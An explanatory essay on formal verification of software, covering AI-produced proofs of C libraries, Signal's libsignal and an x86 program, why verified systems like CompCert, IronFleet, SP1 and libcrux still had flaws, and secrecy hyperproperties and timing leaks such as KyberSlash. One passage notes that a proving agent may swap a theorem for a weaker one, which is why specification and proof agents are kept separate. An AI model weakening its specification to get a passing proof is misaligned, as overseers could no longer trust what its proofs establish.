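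Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it and fail if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that the library preserves data when compressed and decompressed this way.

Claude completed proofs for 239 entry points, or harnesses, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Triggering some of these bugs requires an input of tens of megabytes, a size a fuzzer is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a widely used XML library.

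Published figures for the size of the proofs differ. OpenNET gives about 180 million lines in total, and about 600,000 for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Lim and colleagues also give 600,000 lines as typical. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion lines. At 600,000 lines each, 239 proofs would total 143 million lines, which fits OpenNET's total well. A billion would require more than four million lines per entry point.

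By these figures, each machine instruction took about 33 lines of proof. Nobody has to read those lines, but a model has to generate them, and Lim and colleagues want to reduce the cost of doing so. They also want to reduce repeated work, since a proof about a shared component cannot yet be reused for the next library that uses it.

### What a user of these libraries can conclude

Someone who runs the same compiled program on a RISC-V machine that matches the model can conclude that no file under 64 MB will crash it. Few people do this. Most run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors, in builds without sanitizers, inside larger programs that load other libraries at startup. For them, the theorem is strong evidence that the source code is sound on the code paths the harness exercises, but it doesn't cover their build. If Claude had to patch the library first, the theorem applies to the patched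 version, and users of the old release still have the bug.

The theorems also don't rule out the bugs that the sanitizers fail to detect. A program that overflows from one field of a structure into the next might still meet the specification, and the echo server with only its first patch certainly would.

Lim and colleagues mainly object that the harnesses are too narrow. They illustrate this with an invented library that opens a stream of bytes, reads from it and closes it. Its read function limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the number of bytes remaining. The harness reads only once, at the start, when the two numbers are equal, so it never crashes and the theorem is true. But a program that reads 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream and then requests 40 more will read 16 bytes past the end.

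They compared harnesses with libraries for 29 of the projects and found that a harness called, on average, 22.1% of the functions a library offers to other programs. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. These percentages probably understate how much code the proofs cover, because one call to a parser can run a large part of a library. The percentages also don't capture the order of calls, which is the problem with the invented library, whose harness calls every function but in only one order.

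The proposed remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions, such as open, read 40 bytes, read 40 bytes, close. It skips any call that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream. Every sequence of legal calls can be produced by some input, so a proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. Harnesses of this kind call 89.3% of the functions on average, and fuzzing the libraries with them revealed new bugs.

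A proof would be harder because it needs an invariant that holds after any sequence of calls. For the invented library, the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the stream, and the faulty limit breaks it. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as proof challenges for others.

Anthropic and Theorem also tried stronger specifications. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust, with a Verus proof that it follows a formal description of the behavior of CPython, the standard interpreter. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both interpreters. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases.

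### Signal's encryption code

A library meant to keep messages secret must do more than avoid crashing. On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs of secrecy and authentication for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of AI agents that produced the proofs.

The proofs concern two parts of Signal's protocol. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key, using methods meant to withstand quantum computers as well. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as messages go back and forth. In plain words, the theorems are that when this compiled code runs on a modelled ARM processor, under the stated cryptographic assumptions:

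- an attacker who watches or alters network traffic cannot learn the key from the handshake
- messages that appear to come from a contact do come from that contact
- an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages
- after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys out of the attacker's reach

Cryptographers prove such properties in two ways, and Chaudhuri and colleagues use both. Symbolic proofs assume that nobody can decrypt a message without the key. Computational proofs are more realistic, because they let the attacker run any algorithm that finishes in a reasonable time. They show that breaking the protocol would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

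AlphaProof Code uses separate agents to write specifications and proofs, because an agent that has to prove a theorem may find it easier to replace the theorem with a weaker one. One agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it. Other agents then write proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification.

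This gatekeeping can't help if the approved specification is too weak. One way to check is to put an old bug back into the code and see whether the proof still succeeds. For the echo server, removing the check n + 1 ≤ r should make the proof fail. If it doesn't, the specification doesn't rule out flaw 2. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tested their system on historical bugs. Such tests can only expose weaknesses involving the kinds of mistake that somebody has already made.

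The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, according to the technical report. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a compatible but less precise figure of "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. That is only 0.4% of the total, but it is three times as long as the seL4 kernel, so reading it critically takes a lot of work. The processor model can at least be reused for other ARM programs.

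Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. The proofs don't cover all of that code. They concern a harness program that uses libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation as outside the proof, and reports that the work found no new flaws in the parts it covered.

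Signal users can therefore be much more confident that the verified code does not undermine the protocol, but they can't conclude that their messages are private. The theorems would still hold if a phone generated predictable keys and an attacker guessed them and read everything. They would also hold if the app copied decrypted messages into a log. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the proofs don't cover its software.

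### An ordinary x86 program

Most desktop computers and servers have x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to model than RISC-V's. On 30 October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released a proof in Lean about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Leip believes this is the first published proof to follow such a program from start to finish (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026).

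Much of the difficulty lies in code that runs before the program's own. At startup, glibc compares two pieces of text with a routine it chooses to suit the processor. On the machine Zellic used, this routine has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while its counterpart in the smaller C library used in the RISC-V proofs has 14 instructions and 4 jumps.

The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program can do before then, such as what it can print. The theorem assumes one particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference with the program. Leip presents the release, which came about six weeks after the project began, as a research preview. Its model covers single-threaded programs that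 contain their own copy of glibc. Most Linux programs load a shared copy when they start, so the theorem would not apply to them even on the same processor.

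## Why verified software has still had flaws

Suppose Dafny has accepted a proof of the echo server's copy method. The server could still leak old data for any of four reasons:

- **Code outside the proof.** The method takes r, the length of the packet, as given. If the code that receives packets sets r to the size of the buffer instead, as MongoDB's did, the check n + 1 ≤ r always passes.
- **The software and models underneath.** A compiler bug could remove the check from the program that runs.
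- **The specification.** It could leave out the rule that each byte must come from the current packet.
- **The proof tool.** It could report success without having checked anything.

Researchers have found real examples of each.

### Code outside the proof

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of CompCert and ten other compilers using Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers and compares the checksums. If one differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably has a bug. This works only if the C standard gives the program a single meaning, so Csmith has to avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52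 points on which the standard leaves compilers a choice.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. The first mistranslation they found in CompCert involved the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled program returned 0. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's front end, which processes the source code before it reaches the part that the proof covered. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front end.

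Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, where all the other compilers had them. They spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its development version produce wrong code. This doesn't prove that no bugs were left, and the test programs, which Csmith generated, contained no floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory. But the same method had found bugs in ten other compilers. Csmith later made CompCert's back end stop with internal errors, according to a developer's comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. Such errors do less harm than silently producing a wrong program.

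*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified research prototypes of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. In each system, several servers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems with a tool that duplicates packets, cuts disk writes short and returns spurious errors. They found no bugs in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, although they searched for such bugs for more than eight months.

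Eleven of the 16 bugs were in what the paper calls the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Verdi's server assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. It also separated commands with spaces and newlines but didn't distinguish them from spaces and newlines in a client's data, so a client could hide a second command inside the first. The server also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps could lose both.

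For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, fairly objects that verified software should be compared with software checked by other techniques at the same cost. The study is good evidence of where the remaining bugs were, but it can't show that proof was the best use of the developers' time.

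A case from April 2026 follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which a Claude agent searched for flaws in a copy of the code. The copy had no theorems or documentation, so that the agent would not find out the code was proved and give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with sanitizers, and wrote 48 test files modelled on old zlib flaws. The 105,823,818 fuzzing runs produced four crashing inputs, and the work exposed two flaws.

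One flaw was in the module that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without first checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive that listed a size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first. The round-trip theorem could not have excluded this flaw, because it covers only data produced by lean-zip's own compressor, and an attacker can send any data.

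### The software and models underneath

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory, 24 of them for a header. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the runtime then read a file into a block too small even for the header. Another 156-byte archive could trigger this. When the bug was described, it was in every released version of Lean 4, and a fix was awaiting approval.

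Claude found no memory error in lean-zip's own code. This is probably due more to Lean than to the round-trip theorem, which isn't about memory. The archive module had no theorems, and it also had no memory errors of its own.

The proof about CompCert relied on a formal model of the PowerPC processor, and testing with Csmith exposed a gap in that model. In two cases, CompCert generated an instruction containing the number 44,432, which was too large for its 16-bit field. The model didn't include this size limit, so the proof was valid for the model but didn't rule out the error on a real processor. The assembler, which processes CompCert's output, rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted.

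In Verdi, a function generated from proved code called itself once for each log entry that a recovering server had missed. When that server had missed more than 500,000 entries, the function used up the stack and crashed the leading server. The proof did not cover how much stack the function would need.

### Specifications that allow the flaw

When a client of a distributed system gets no answer, it sends its request again. The servers must recognise the duplicate, or a request to add 1 may add 2. IronFleet's server did this correctly, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the duplicate detection by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers agreed that their specification did not require duplicate detection. They did not accept that this was a bug, because they had already known about it and did not understand the consistency property they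 had proved to include duplicate detection. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

A theorem's assumptions can also exclude the inputs that cause a failure. SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. In October 2025 its maker, Succinct Labs, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified 62 of its instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V specification. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) describes how running a standard RISC-V test suite then revealed an error in one of the verified instructions, a jump instruction.

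The processor should add two numbers, set the last bit of the sum to 0, and jump to the resulting address. SP1 omitted the second step, so it failed whenever the last bit was 1. The theorem about this instruction was true, but it assumed that the sum was already a multiple of four, so it didn't cover any of the inputs that failed. Compilers rarely produce such jumps, but Gunton notes that an attacker might use one to stop the system from producing its evidence. Succinct fixed the instruction in its next release.

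An audit with a language model then listed each theorem beside its assumptions and found more problems. A copying mistake had made the theorem for one instruction assume that the same value was both 0 and 1. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the proof. The instruction was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone removed the mistake. Other theorems, for instructions that load two or four bytes, described loading only one. By Gunton's count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

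### Proof tools that report success too easily

IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each file and read its output to see whether verification had succeeded. If Dafny's solver crashed, Dafny still printed a line reporting no errors, followed by a message about the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the first line, so when the solver crashed it would approve any program, even one that asserted that false was true.

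The crash was a real possibility because IronFleet's distribution included a 64-bit solver with 32-bit libraries, so the solver could not start. Fonseca and colleagues also found that interrupting Dafny on Linux or macOS made it report the files as verified. In both cases, the part of the tool that reasons about proofs worked correctly, and the error was in the code around it.

### The dispute over libcrux

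In 2026, the question of whether a tool had really checked the software's proofs came up again with libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library includes ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, a method for signing messages, both designed to withstand quantum computers. Cryspen marketed it as formally verified and as offering "the highest level of assurance", according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026).

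In December 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) recorded a serious flaw in which unverified fallback code produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures on some ARM systems. On 5 February 2026, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, of Symbolic Software, published several more. One was in the related library hpke-rs, where a 32-bit message counter could wrap round to zero, causing the library to encrypt two messages with a number it must never use twice.

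A week later, Cryspen's Karthikeyan Bhargavan replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that so far nobody had found a bug in verified code. Bhargavan also described the record of HACL*, an older library used in Firefox and Linux. Its 245,000 lines of proved source generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. Between 2017 and 2026, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved C that adapt the library to different platforms.

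Kobeissi's answer appeared the same day. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and one in a proof. The first is easy to check. ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits, and later expands a shortened number y to 3329 × y / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. To round a division this way, a program adds half the divisor before dividing, which here is 2^(d−1). The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and the right number for the shortening step. With d = 1 and y = 0, it gives 832 instead of 0. (Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly in saying that the result is wrong for every input at each size it lists. With d = 11, zero still expands to zero.)

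The second error was a missing conversion step, so the specification added two quantities in incompatible forms. The third was the false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit.

The Rust code computed what the ML-KEM standard requires in both places where the specification was wrong, so the code did not match the specification. An attempt at a complete proof would therefore have failed and exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software is wrong to argue that even a complete proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition.

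It went unnoticed because the project's default build accepted the proofs for these modules without checking them. According to Symbolic Software, no automated build ever turned on full checking, although the project's status page listed the modules as verified. This account of the modules conflicts with Bhargavan's earlier statement that every change must reverify all the code before the project accepts it.

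The number of reported flaws depends on the date and on what is counted. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (7 April 2026) counted sixteen across six projects. The last revision of Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (25 June 2026) reports thirteen in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine are in unverified code and four are in specifications and proofs, including a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA. The revision attributes the libraries to CE Labs because Cryspen had transferred its cryptographic engineering to that new company the same day, according to Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026). None of the later posts listed on Cryspen's blog has a title that presents it as a reply.

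Bhargavan's statement is accurate if "verified code" means the program that runs, since all four errors are in specifications or proofs. But a customer who took it to mean that a machine had checked every proof on the status page would be wrong. The most dangerous flaws, such as the repeated number, were in unverified code, which fits Bhargavan's account of HACL*.

A second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into the proof language F*. It presents five deliberately insecure programs that pass their tests and that hax translates without a warning. These are constructed examples, not flaws in libcrux, but they matter to anyone who would accept a proof from a programmer they don't trust.

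### Whether proof puts doubt in a better place

Computer scientists were arguing about the value of program proofs long before any of these systems existed. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that such proofs would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They said mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, discuss it and use the result, and that nobody would do this for a long and tedious proof about a program. They added that real programs keep changing and that their specifications are themselves complex. In a harsher earlier version, they called verification "bound to fail in its primary purpose".

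The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that only observation can show whether a physical machine behaves like the model in the proof. Herley and van Oorschot later made much the same objection to security proofs.

Fetzer's point is correct, and the PowerPC bugs are a small example of it. But it applies to every use of mathematics in engineering, and it is no reason to expect a large gap between the model and the machine.

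The 1979 argument has held up less well. Nobody has to read a proof that a proof checker's small kernel has checked, and *On Proofs, Programs, and Houses* (Recto, 2020) cites CompCert and seL4 as evidence that De Millo and colleagues were too pessimistic. *A Clever Way To Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), a post on Lipton's own blog, quoted Csmith's failure to break CompCert. But people still have to read the specification, and the wrong constant in libcrux sat in a public file for 18 months. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) accepts that programming and proof are social activities, but argues that formal verification doesn't conflict with this and should make the collaboration easier.

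Keles argued in November 2026 that the definitions, models and provers behind a proof still need outside review. CompCert and seL4 received that review over many years, from referees and from people who built on them. Such review is more urgent now that AI produces far more proofs than a community like that can examine. Keles would therefore drop the phrase "formally verified software" and have people name the properties they proved.

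Tolmach and Klaus had similarly argued in September that the bottleneck has moved from finding proofs to choosing models and specifications. In one of their examples, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of the agreement protocol in etcd, a widely used database. Claude produced essentially the model in the protocol's original paper. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

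The usual defence of verification is that it leaves a smaller, more readable part of the system in doubt. There is good evidence that this part is smaller. Most of HACL*'s bugs were in the 1,800 lines of adapting code, and Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in interface components that typically have a few hundred lines. They also explain why proved code does so well. A mistake in ordinary code is enough to cause a failure, but a mistake in proved code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tool, hides it.

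The second mistake may not be independent of the first. *Formal methods and LLM generated mathematical proofs* (2026) describes verification as writing a program twice and calling one version the specification. If the same people write both, they may misunderstand the task in the same way. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which separately written programs shared many errors. But a specification can be much simpler than a second program, because it doesn't have to describe how to compute anything. For example, the echo server's rule about old data is a single inequality. A proof also compares the program with the specification on every input.

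Verification can leave people with less to check, but it is harder to argue that what remains is easier to read, and having less to check helps little if people look in the wrong place. SP1's unjustified assumption was in the theorem statement, with a comment beside it, yet it drew attention only after a test failed. Someone who read all of lean-zip's theorems would have had no reason to look for an overflow in Lean's memory allocator. In libcrux, a reader who trusted the status page would have skipped the modules that contained the errors.

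Testers can at least start from an accurate list of assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the interfaces and tools around proved code, and these automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed the tests after finding those bugs, so the tests would probably do less well on new ones. For the echo server, testers could check the few lines that receive a packet and set r, using empty packets, short packets and packets that arrive just after a longer one, because the proof does not check the value those lines give r.

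## Secrecy and timing, which no single run can show

The proof about the echo server relies on the rule n + 1 ≤ r, which keeps every reply within the current packet. The server's clients care that nobody else learns what they sent, and that requirement is logically different from a rule about array bounds.

### Rules that one trace can break

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a trace as an infinite sequence of program states, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set. For example, "never writes outside an array" is the set of all traces without such a write. Two kinds of trace property are especially important:

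- A **safety** property forbids some bad event. If a trace breaks the property, it does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, then σ has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- A **liveness** property requires some good event to happen eventually, such as a reply to every request. Every finite beginning of a trace has at least one continuation in P.

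Alpern and Schneider prove that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The two need different proofs. In the Dafny proof of the copy loop, an invariant showed that the loop stays in bounds, which is a safety property. The quantity n − i, which falls on every pass, showed that the loop ends, which is a liveness property. A finite run can show that a program breaks a safety property but not that it breaks a liveness property, since a client who has waited an hour for a reply may still get one.

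Secrecy is not a trace property. Suppose three programs each receive a secret bit h and print one bit. Program A always prints 0, program B always prints 1, and program C prints h. Only C reveals the secret. If secrecy were a set of allowed traces, the set would have to include A's trace "h is 0, prints 0" and B's trace "h is 1, prints 1". These are C's only traces, so C would count as secure too. Whether printing 1 leaks the secret depends on what the program would have printed if h had been 0.

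### Noninterference and hyperproperties

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, turned this comparison into a definition. A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if nothing G does affects what G′ can see. More precisely, for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′:

out(u, w) = out(u, w without G's commands)

Here out(u, w) is what u sees after the system has carried out w. This requirement is called noninterference.

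The echo server's second flaw breaks it, because removing the first client's packet from w changes the second client's reply from the first client's data to 64 zeros.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a general form for such requirements. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, where each set is the complete behaviour of one allowed system. A program with trace set T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, which one can check trace by trace. It satisfies a hyperproperty **H** if T ∈ **H**, which may depend on how the traces in T compare with one another. Secrecy is one example. Another is "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second", because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

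A simple hyperproperty for secrecy is observational determinism. If ≈ means "looks the same to the outsider", it requires:

for all t, t′ ∈ T: if t and t′ start in states that are ≈, then t ≈ t′

In plain words, if two runs differ only in their secrets, an outsider cannot tell them apart.

To apply this to flaw 2, we can treat the first client's packet as a secret that is fixed at the start, and the second client as the outsider. The first client sends the number 64 followed by 64 As in the first run, and by 64 Bs in the second. The second client sends the single byte 64 both times, and receives As in the first run and Bs in the second. The two runs together are a witness to the leak, but neither is a witness by itself, because a server that pads every short reply with As could produce the first run without revealing anything.

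A single run can still break the rule n + 1 ≤ r, but that rule is stricter than secrecy. A server that filled `in` with zeros after each reply would break the rule whenever it sent some of those zeros, yet it would leak nothing. Another test, searching one client's replies for a random string that another client sent, is too lenient. A server that added 1 to every old byte before sending it would pass that test but fail a comparison of two runs.

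### Checking two copies at once

Existing tools mostly check one run at a time, but a programmer can put both runs into one program. This is called self-composition. The basic version runs a program P and then a copy of P in which every variable has a new name. For the echo server, it could look like this:

```
choose any packets a1, a2 and b
start two separate copies of the server, S1 and S2
send a1 to S1 and a2 to S2        // the earlier client's secret
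x1 = reply of S1 to b             // the later client's packet,
x2 = reply of S2 to b             // the same for both copies
assert x1 == x2
```

The claim that the combined program's assertion never fails is an ordinary safety property. A fuzzer can look for three packets that make the assertion fail, and a proof tool can try to show that none exist. With both length checks in place, the proof is easy, because `x1` and `x2` contain only bytes of `b`. This version gives each copy only one packet before `b`. To cover longer histories, it would have to allow any number.

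Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works whenever some fixed number k of traces is always enough to expose a violation, because it can then check an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system. For instance, a system might split a secret into k shares, so that anyone with all k can reconstruct it. If each run reveals one share, it takes k runs to show that the system gives away the whole secret. The method cannot handle a policy that covers every possible k at once, because no fixed number of copies is enough.

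For some definitions of secrecy, even a flaw can be impossible to demonstrate by running the program. Many systems make choices that users can't predict, such as which thread runs next, and observational determinism would not let an outsider see any effect of them. Generalized noninterference is more permissive. It requires that for any two traces of the system, there is a third with the secret inputs of one and everything the outsider sees in the other. A tester who hasn't found the third trace can't conclude that it doesn't exist, because the next run may produce it. Clarkson and Schneider show that any finite set of observations is compatible with a policy of this kind. The rule that one successful attack proves a program insecure therefore holds only for some definitions of security.

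### Correct implementations that leak

Programmers often start with a specification that leaves some choices open and then write a program that makes those choices. The program refines the specification if it does only what the specification allows, so its traces are a subset of the allowed ones. Refinement preserves every trace property, but not always secrecy.

Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so the system keeps the secret under a definition that considers only which outputs are possible. A program that always outputs h is a valid refinement of this system, but it reveals the secret.

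The echo server's specification could contain the same trap. Suppose it requires the server to send n bytes and adds that any bytes beyond the end of the packet "may have any value". A server that chose those bytes at random would satisfy this specification and leak nothing. The server with flaw 2 also satisfies it while leaking old data, because the old data is one of the allowed values. So a proof that code does only what its specification allows, like the 2009 proof about seL4, is not enough to establish secrecy.

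Observational determinism does survive refinement. If all the traces with the same public start look alike to an outsider, removing some of them cannot make the rest look different from one another. To use this property, whoever writes the specification has to settle every choice that an outsider could see, for example by requiring the extra bytes to be zeros.

### Releasing information on purpose

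Few useful programs satisfy noninterference completely. A password check has to treat right and wrong guesses differently, so each answer reveals one bit about the password. Programmers therefore need to declassify some information, meaning they mark it as safe to release.

Comparing two runs can allow for this by considering only pairs of runs that release the same information. Suppose an attacker guesses "aardvark". The two runs may use any two passwords other than "aardvark", and the attacker must not be able to tell the runs apart. Both runs return "wrong", so that answer doesn't violate the requirement.

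If a program compares a guessed password with the real one letter by letter and stops at the first mismatch, it takes slightly longer when the first letter is right. An attacker who can measure this can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, this reduces the maximum number of guesses from 26^8, about 209 billion, to 8 × 26 = 208. An early timing attack recovered passwords on the TENEX operating system, as Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues recount in *KyberSlash* (2025).

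Declassification also needs a limit on repetition. The rule about pairs of runs allows each guess to reveal one bit, so an attacker with unlimited guesses will eventually find the password even if the check is perfect.

### What constant-time code must hide

Cryptographic libraries defend against timing attacks with constant-time code. The name is a little misleading. Such code may take longer for a longer message, but its timing must not depend on secrets. Nobody can predict the exact duration of a run from the source code, so programmers use a leakage model, a list of what they assume an attacker can observe at each step. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, describe three kinds of observation:

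- which way the program goes at each branch
- which memory addresses it reads and writes, since these affect the processor's caches
- the size of the operands of instructions, such as division, that take longer for some numbers than for others

Their example is a function that copies part of an array from a secret starting position. The obvious version uses an `if` to test whether each element belongs to the part, so the branches it takes reveal the position. A second version replaces the `if` with arithmetic, but it keeps writing to the first output element until it reaches the secret position and only then moves on, so the addresses it writes to reveal the position. The secure version goes through every combination of input and output element and uses arithmetic to discard the ones it doesn't need. To copy 100 elements out of 1,000, it takes 100,000 steps, while the obvious version takes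 1,000.

Constant-time security is then a hyperproperty. Whenever two runs have the same public inputs and public outputs, they must produce the same sequence of observations. Including the outputs allows some useful shortcuts. The NaCl library, for example, first checks whether an encrypted message is authentic and skips decryption if it isn't. That branch depends on the secret key, but the failure is visible in the function's result anyway.

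Almeida and colleagues' tool, ct-verif, checks this with a form of self-composition. It gives every variable a shadow copy for the second run. Before each branch, it asserts that the condition has the same value in both runs, and before each memory access it does the same for the address. General self-composition takes a lot of computation because the two runs may take different paths. ct-verif usually has to follow only one path for both runs, because a difference in path is already a violation. The researchers proved in Coq, for a small language and without the exception for public outputs, that the combined program is safe exactly when the original is constant-time.

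The tool could handle real libraries. It took 39 seconds to build the combined program for NaCl's SHA-512 hash function, which came to about 20,000 lines in the form the tool analyses, and 4 seconds to verify it. But the prototype's leakage model includes only branches and memory addresses, so a program that divides a secret number could pass even if the division's running time depends on that number.

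### KyberSlash

Kyber is the key-agreement method that NIST standardised as ML-KEM. Its official reference code had no secret-dependent branches or memory accesses, but it did divide secret numbers by 3,329. Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so programmers could reasonably expect this to be harmless. But when Bernstein and colleagues set GCC to produce small code instead of fast code, a common choice for small devices, it generally kept the division instruction. On many processors, how long that instruction takes depends on the numbers being divided.

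An attacker can send chosen encrypted messages and time how long the victim takes to process them. The researchers found two divisions in the code whose timing revealed the secret key. On a Raspberry Pi 2, timing the first division recovered the key in all ten trials, in two to four hours each. On a small Arm microcontroller, timing the second took under four minutes and also succeeded in all ten trials.

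Some of the researchers had found the first division while trying to prove a Rust version of Kyber correct. They translated it into the proof language F*, where a library has separate types for secret and public integers. The library doesn't define division for secret integers or allow them as array indexes, much as the `run` function for database queries accepts only a `Query`. The type checker therefore flagged the division at once.

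The type checker missed the second division because the researchers had declassified the output of encryption, marking it as public. That is correct for a message that someone is about to send. But Kyber also encrypts during decryption, when it encrypts the decrypted message again and compares the result with what it received, to detect tampering. The output of this second encryption reveals whether an attacker's modified message decrypted to a particular value. Once the researchers corrected the label, the type checker flagged this division too.

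They also adapted Valgrind, a tool that observes compiled programs as they run, to report divisions that involve secrets. It found all the KyberSlash divisions and similar ones in code for other encryption methods. Unlike the type checker, it works on the compiled program, but it covers only the paths a test takes and the compiler settings somebody tried.

### Compilers that put the branches back

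KyberSlash depended on a choice of instruction, but compilers can also add branches to code that has none. To choose between x and y without a branch, programmers often compute a mask that is all ones or all zeros and then combine the values like this:

```
r = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask)
```

Compilers can now do enough algebra to recognise this as a choice. LLVM, the system behind the Clang compiler, first rewrites it as an abstract "select" operation, which it may then turn into a branch. The C language allows this because it defines a program's results but not how long they take. If LLVM does produce a branch, the compiled program is still a correct refinement of the source, but its timing can reveal the secret.

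Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, with 23 versions of GCC and LLVM and up to seven optimisation levels. They then ran the code in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the traces. After they filtered out leaks already in the source, 7.5% of the 5,716 programs they built successfully had a branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had a memory address that did.

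These leaks affected five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of them. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, some versions of LLVM turned a HACL* selection like the one above into a branch. On 32-bit Arm, LLVM loaded the chosen value from an address that depended on the secret. Switching off optimisation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

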